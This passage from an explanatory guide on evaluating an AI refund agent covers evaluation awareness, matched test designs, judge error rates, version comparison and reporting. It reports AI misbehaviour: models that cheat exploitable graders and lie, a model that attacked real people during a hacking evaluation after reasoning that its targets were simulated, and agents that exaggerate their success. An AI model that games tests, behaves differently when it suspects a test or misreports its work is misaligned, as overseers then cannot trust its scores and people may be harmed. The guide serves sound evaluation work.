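| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |

If the shop had only the 7% figure, it would think that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheats. But this result comes from adding one sentence in one environment. peralice calls the work very tentative and describes the sentence as an obvious cue unlike anything in normal use. Because such runs are expensive, peralice chose the most telling change from an earlier experiment, so its effect may be larger than a typical one. The post's first title called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice dropped it, no longer sure that it was true, and pointed to a comment by another user, Tim Hua.

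The sentence could also work as a reminder to follow the rules, because it mentions that the model's *behaviour* is under examination. A model might respond the same way to "please follow the rules", which wouldn't be evaluation awareness. Separating the two explanations would require at least one more version of the prompt, with a reminder that doesn't mention a benchmark.

Other results in the post, though, make recognition of the honeypot a plausible explanation. On a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. peralice then tried an ordinary coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws, raising the target to make an honest solution hard, and Fable 5.2 cheated. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

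### When recognising a simulation makes no difference

An incident at AISI in July 2026 suggests that agents don't always behave better in tests, which would mean that a test score is not always an upper limit on quality. During a hacking evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations.

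The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

An agent's belief that the situation isn't real can thus lower its score as well as raise it. The refund agent might skip the question about the amount on "TEST" orders because no real customer would lose money. The shop can't predict whether the belief will raise or lower the score, so it has to measure the effect.

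### Is metagaming over-read?

Some critics think that researchers read too much into this kind of reasoning. A language model receives only text, and a capable one will consider where that text came from. Noticing that a task looks artificial is a sign of good reading. The definition of metagaming also depends on what lies outside "the story of the task", which only the person who wrote the task knows exactly. It would arguably even cover a model's reasoning about how to avoid metagaming.

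A related criticism is that many bad habits of AI agents look more like reflexes left over from training than like the pursuit of a reward. For example, a coding agent that exaggerates its success often keeps doing so after the user has complained, even though this is unlikely to win approval.

Reflexes alone don't easily explain the July experiment, because the models' behaviour followed whatever they had come to believe about the grader. But the experiment used unfinished models and models trained to have the habit, so it reveals little about how often a finished support agent acts this way in ordinary use. OpenAI also claims less than the word "metagaming" may suggest. It describes metagaming as harmless in itself and found no sign that the model had adopted a malicious character. It also acknowledges that the model's elaborate reasoning often made it hard to tell whether the model thought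 it was in a test at all.

The refund shop doesn't need to settle whether the agent treats "TEST" orders differently out of strategy or habit, because the score is wrong by the same amount either way.

### A matched test for the refund agent

The shop can measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without signs of grading:

1. Write 300 tasks based on real refund requests, and make two versions of each. One has a "TEST" order number, a customer called Jane Doe and a line saying that the conversation will be scored. The other has an ordinary order number and name and no such line. The facts, the policy and the tools are the same in both.
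2. Run the agent on both versions from the same clean database. If a model plays the customer, don't tell it which version it is in.
3. Before grading, give all order numbers and names the same format, delete the line about scoring and shuffle the transcripts.
4. Have the judge grade every transcript with the same prompt, and have people label a random sample from each version.

The third step keeps the judge from knowing which conversations were tests. If it knew, it might grade them differently, just as judges became more lenient when a prompt mentioned the consequences of their verdicts. A remark by the agent such as "This looks like a test order" can be deleted. But if the agent wrote "since this is a test, I'll skip the identity check", deleting the remark would remove evidence that it behaved differently because it thought it was being tested. A person should grade those few conversations.

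Suppose the judge's verdicts on the customer's agreement come out like this:

| | Passes without signs | Fails without signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with signs | 174 | 51 | 225 |
| Fails with signs | 24 | 51 | 75 |
| Total | 198 | 102 | 300 |

The pass rate is 75% with signs of a test and 66% without, a gap of 9 points. Only the 75 tasks with different verdicts contribute to it. If b is the 51 that passed only with signs, c the 24 that passed only without, and n the number of tasks, the 95% interval is

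(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or 9 points plus or minus 5.6. Chance alone would produce some differing verdicts, because the agent varies from run to run, but it would split them about evenly.

The true gap is probably larger, about 14 points, because this judge's scores show only 65% of any real difference. This assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on both versions. Its errors may differ if the agent writes more carefully when it notices a test, but the human labels from each version should reveal any large difference in those errors.

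The shop can repeat the test with one sign at a time to learn which sign matters. As in the bias tests, it should also include a neutral edit, such as adding the sentence "This conversation is part of the returns service".

### Comparing with real conversations

The version without signs is only the shop's best imitation of real use, so the shop should also score a random sample of real conversations with the same agent version, mixed with the test transcripts so that the judge can't tell them apart. If 66% of the real conversations pass, the imitation is probably adequate. If only 55% pass, either the agent still recognises the tests or real customers are harder to serve. Real customers send vaguer messages than simulated customers do, and more of their orders may involve a restocking fee. The shop can correct for the difference in restocking fees by weighting the real sample to match the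 tests' share of such orders, but the difference in vagueness will remain.

The shop can narrow the question further by replaying real requests. It takes the opening message of a real conversation, replaces the personal details, connects the agent to a copy of the database and lets it handle the request again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar evaluation, which forecasts misbehaviour by simulating the company's internal coding traffic. A replay is limited because the original customer cannot answer the agent's questions.

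The shop needs no imitation for criteria that code can check. It can count how often a successful identity check came before the refund call in all its real conversations and in all its tests. A clear difference between the two rates would be a reason to doubt the results on the judged criteria too.

### What a null result can show

Suppose the two versions get the same pass rate, with 75 differing verdicts split almost evenly. The interval is then about plus or minus 5.7 points, which corresponds to almost 9 points of true quality. The shop can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. Narrowing the margin to 3 points of true quality would take about 2,500 pairs of conversations.

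A more serious problem is that **the agent may have treated both versions as tests**. In the earlier example, the agent followed the policy 20 points more often when it believed it was in a test, and it believed this in 90% of test conversations. Suppose that removing the obvious signs lowers this share only to 75%. The matched test would then find a gap of

(0.90 − 0.75) × 20 = 3 points,

while the gap between tests and real use is almost 18. With 300 tasks, the shop would probably see no significant difference and might conclude that all was well.

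The shop can check how realistic its tests are by giving a capable model the first few messages of a mix of real and test conversations and asking which are which. If the model guesses no better than chance, the agent probably can't tell them apart either. If it sorts most of them correctly, the tests contain signs that the shop has overlooked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so. An agent that can tell the difference may still not mention it.

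Equal pass rates can also hide changes that cancel out. The agent might ask for agreement more carefully on some "TEST" orders and skip it on others because no money is at stake. To detect this, the shop can run the version without signs twice. If the verdicts differ on 40 tasks between those two runs but on 75 tasks between the two versions, the signs are changing the agent's behaviour even though the pass rate is the same.

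The shop should also check that its test can detect a real effect. It can instruct a copy of the agent to skip the question about the amount in one of every five conversations, except when the order number starts with "TEST". If the matched test doesn't detect the difference, the sample is too small or the judge misses too many breaches. If it does, the shop knows the grading works, but a real agent might respond to subtler signs than the ones the shop varied.

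## Comparing agent versions and deciding on a release

The refund shop has a new version of its agent and must decide whether to release it. The judge checks whether the customer agreed to the amount before the refund call, and it passes 80% of the new version's conversations and 75% of the old one's. If the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% on both versions, the Rogan–Gladen correction raises the estimated gain from 5 points to 7.7. But the shop measured those error rates on the old version, and a lower specificity on the new one would shrink the gain or reverse it.

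| Judge's specificity on the new agent | New agent's corrected pass rate | Gain over the old agent's 69.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76.9% | 7.7 points |
| 60% | 72.7% | 3.5 points |
| 55% | 70.0% | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | −2.6 points |

### Why the judge's error rates depend on the agent

Specificity is an average over different kinds of breach, so it depends on which breaches an agent commits. Suppose the judge catches 90% of obvious breaches, such as a refund call before the agent has mentioned any amount, but only 50% of subtle ones, such as a refund issued after the customer replies "OK, and how long does that take?" If half of the old agent's breaches are obvious, the judge's specificity on that agent is 70%.

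The engineers then tell the agent always to state the amount first. It does, but it often treats any "OK" as agreement, so some of the obvious breaches become subtle ones. If only a quarter of the new agent's breaches are obvious, the specificity is

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%.

The judge still uses the same model and prompt, and it catches each kind of breach as well as before. Lee and colleagues justify assuming constant error rates because teams usually keep the same judge and prompt, but this example shows that the assumption can fail even then. Tuning the agent against the judge makes such a shift more likely.

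Raw agreement would hardly reveal the problem, because it falls only from 87% to 85% even though more than half of the apparent gain has disappeared. Measuring the new specificity directly is also difficult, because a random sample of 200 new conversations would contain only about 55 breaches. The estimate would be 60% plus or minus 13 points, which doesn't rule out the old 70%.

*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes a study of whether developers should switch to a new model. Fourteen models judged one another's output. They accepted more than 96% of correct work but caught less than 25% of faulty work, and a model's Elo rating, a common ranking score, didn't predict how well it caught faults. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, majority voting reduced the worst error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. A correction based on human labels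 for the output of five models reduced it to 1.2%, but the labelling took about 200 hours.

### Labelling both versions on the same tasks

The shop can estimate the gain directly from human labels and use the judge only to choose which conversations people read:

1. Run both versions on the same 1,000 tasks, each from a clean database, and grade every transcript with the same judge.
2. Group the tasks by whether the judge passed both versions, neither, or only one.
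3. Draw 200 tasks at random within these groups, taking a larger share of the tasks on which the verdicts differ.
4. Have people label both transcripts for each task, in shuffled order, without seeing the version or the judge's verdict.
5. Weight each group by its size.

Suppose the results look like this:

| Judge's verdicts | Tasks | Labelled | People pass only the new version | People pass only the old version | Estimated net gain in tasks |
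|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new version passes | 110 | 55 | 27 | 1 | +52 |
| Only the old version passes | 60 | 30 | 1 | 13 | −24 |
| Same verdict for both | 830 | 115 | 4 | 3 | +7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 32 | 17 | +35 |

In the top row, the new version is ahead by 26 tasks out of 55, which scales to 52 out of 110. The total gain is 35 tasks in 1,000, or 3.5 points. Without weighting, the shop would subtract 17 from 32, divide the result by 200, and report 7.5 points. The weighted estimate remains valid even if the judge has different error rates on the two versions, because the judge's verdicts only sort the tasks into groups.

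The 95% interval is 3.5 points plus or minus 4.4. Each design below uses 400 labelled transcripts, which take about 133 hours to read.

| Design | Margin |
|---|---|
| 200 different tasks for each version | ±8.9 points |
| The same 200 random tasks for both | ±5.1 points |
| The same 200 tasks, with extra labels where the verdicts differ | ±4.4 points |

Using the same tasks helps because many refund requests are easy or hard for both versions, and those differences between tasks cancel out. Extra human labels on tasks where the judge's verdicts on the two versions differ help because human verdicts differ far more often on those tasks. The shop should still label some tasks where the judge's verdicts match. People preferred one version on 7 of the 115 such tasks it labelled, and this group accounts for about three-quarters of the remaining uncertainty.

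A real customer talks to only one version, so a comparison on live traffic can't use this pairing. The shop would assign customers to versions at random and accept the wider margin of error.

### When the sample is too small

The interval runs from −0.9 to 7.9 points, so the new agent could be slightly worse than the old one or much better. Whether that is enough evidence depends on the decision. The sample is too small if the shop requires the new version to be better before releasing it. But if the new version costs half as much to run and the shop would accept a loss of up to 2 points, the sample is large enough, because the interval rules out a bigger loss.

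The shop should write down its rule before anyone labels a conversation. Otherwise it can choose whichever rule permits the release.

Reducing the margin of error to 3.5 points would take about 325 labelled tasks, or roughly 215 hours of reading. Even then, if the true gain were 3.5 points, the interval would exclude zero only half the time. The shop may do better to fix the agent's handling of "OK" than to spend weeks measuring a small difference. If the gain had been 7.7 points, 200 tasks would usually have been enough to confirm it.

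### When to validate the judge again

| What changed | What to check |
|---|---|
| The judge model | Grade saved transcripts with both judges, then label those with different verdicts and a sample of the rest |
| The judge's prompt, the rubric or the refund policy | Grade saved transcripts again on every criterion, and relabel them if a criterion's meaning changed |
| The agent's model, instructions or tools | Label conversations from the new version |
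| The mix of customers, such as after a launch in another country | Label a random sample of recent conversations |
| Nothing the shop knows of | Grade the same saved transcripts every week, and label some recent conversations |

A change to one rule can affect verdicts on the others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues) found that judges were more lenient about a rule when it was part of a larger set. In one example, a chatbot encouraged a user to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the response against the rule on regulated advice alone, but none when it checked the response against OpenAI's whole Model Spec, a long document that includes the same rule.

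For every model tested, the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning didn't reliably reduce it, while clearer rules and further training of the judge did. So if the shop adds ten clauses about gift cards to its policy, the judge could become more lenient in judging whether the customer agreed, even though nobody changed that criterion.

The last row of the table matters because providers sometimes change a hosted model without notice, as Norman and colleagues warn. Grading 100 saved transcripts on four criteria each week takes only 400 calls and can reveal a change in the judge. It can't reveal a change in the agent or the customers, so the shop also needs recent labels.

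Netflix does this on a larger scale. It uses a judge to check AI-written explanations of why a member might like a title. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), people score about 300 explanations a week, and Netflix recalibrates the judge if its verdicts drift from theirs. People must approve any change to the rubric, and they can quickly restore the previous version. Netflix hasn't published figures showing how much the system improved its results. Its explanations are also short, whereas 300 refund transcripts would take 100 hours to read. The shop could label 30 a week and combine the labels from several weeks, but it would then notice a change later.

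### Google's guidance and the minimum validation protocol

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes guidance on auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. The guidance overlaps considerably with the five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" that Norman and colleagues had proposed in June.

| Check | Google's guidance | Norman and colleagues' protocol |
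|---|---|---|
| Stability | Grade the same output several times; large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric | Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored replies |
| Agreement with people | Use measures corrected for chance | Make kappa or Krippendorff's alpha the headline figure, on at least two benchmarks that cover both preferences and correctness |
| Bias | Use a separate judge for each criterion, and compare at least two models | Show pairs in both orders; if reliability exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 |

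Both sources recommend correcting agreement for chance. Norman and colleagues specify more precisely what to run and report, but for the shop's single conversations, Google's advice on separate judges is easier to apply than a test of answer order.

Each check has limits. *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of judges that audit whether a model followed its instructions, found that verdicts can be stable even when the reasoning behind them is fragile. Google suggests that agreement between models can help teams spot declining evaluation quality without immediate human review, but judges with the same blind spots will keep agreeing as quality falls. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

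Google warns that judges may favour related models. According to Google Cloud's *Evaluate a judge model*, Google's evaluation service uses a Gemini model as the judge. A team that tests a Gemini-based agent there should therefore check for this bias.

The protocol is best used to decide whether a judge is good enough to start using. The refund judge could complete every step that applies to it and still grade the new agent more leniently than the old one. Norman and colleagues don't ask for new labels when the agent changes, or for checks on gaming and evaluation awareness, and their experiments covered only English text. Lagonsin's account of Google's guidance doesn't mention new labels or either check.

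### What to report

Someone outside the shop can't assess "the new agent scored 80%". A useful report on the comparison would contain the following:

| Item | What the shop would report |
|---|---|
| Agent and judge | Exact versions of both, the judge's settings and its full prompt |
| Criteria | The complete wording, the rule for "unknown" and the refund policy in force |
| Tasks | 1,000 tasks, the same for both versions, with one attempt each; the number of "unknown" verdicts |
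| Human sample | 200 tasks, how the shop chose and weighted them, who labelled them, what the reviewers could see and how often they agreed |
| Error rates | Sensitivity and specificity for each version, with intervals |
| Result | A gain of 3.5 points (95% interval −0.9 to 7.9) from weighted human labels; the judge's raw scores showed a gain of 5 |
| Gaming | How many versions the engineers tried against this judge, a second judge's scores, and any forbidden actions found |
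| Evaluation awareness | Pass rates with and without signs of a test, and on real conversations |

The report should state how many versions were tried, because a 5-point lead means less if the new agent is the best of 40 candidates that the same judge scored. If reviewers found cheating, the report should also show how the result changes when the attempts that involved cheating are counted as failures or left out, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

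### Weighing the cost of a missed breach

With a specificity of 60%, the judge wrongly passes about 109 of the new agent's 1,000 conversations, or roughly one in seven of its 800 passes. If reviewers catch every breach and the shop can still undo the harm, reading all the passes is worthwhile only when a missed breach costs the shop more than about seven reviews, which take nearly two and a half hours of a reviewer's time. A missed breach costs much less than that if the customer would happily have accepted $36, but it may cost far more if a refund went to a stranger's card.

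False alarms also waste analysts' time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that monitor MagicSchool's AI products for schools. Only 0.6% of their flags were correct, so analysts had to read about 167 to find one real failure. The team made the rubrics more lenient, chose a judge model for each evaluator, and flagged an output only if it failed every repeated run. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of the worst failures. Because that set didn't include milder failures, it can't be used to measure how many of them the more lenient rubrics now miss.

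AICET's researchers cut the worst error to 2.8% with almost the opposite rule, rejecting an output if at least 4 of 14 judges objected. The refund shop could use both rules. It might alert a person about unclear explanations only when every run fails the conversation, while a single failed run should be enough for a missing agreement on a large refund.

The same reasoning applies to larger decisions:

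| Decision | Harm from missed breaches | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which drafts of the agent's instructions to develop further | Small, because later tests can catch them | The judge's score alone |
| Whether to release a version that issues ordinary refunds | Moderate, but repeated across many customers | Fresh human labels, plus checks for gaming and evaluation awareness |
| Whether to let the agent refund to a different card | Severe for each customer affected | Limits in the refund tool and human approval of each request |

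A clean score gives little reassurance about rare but severe breaches. Suppose a judge that catches 60% of such breaches flags none in 1,000 conversations. The shop can then be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.5%, which could still mean up to about 500 breaches a year if the agent handles 100,000 conversations.

Given the new agent's interval of −0.9 to 7.9 points on ordinary refunds, the shop could keep the old version until the engineers have fixed the handling of "OK". Or it could give the new version to a random tenth of its customers, require a person to approve large refunds, and label a sample of the real conversations before expanding the release.
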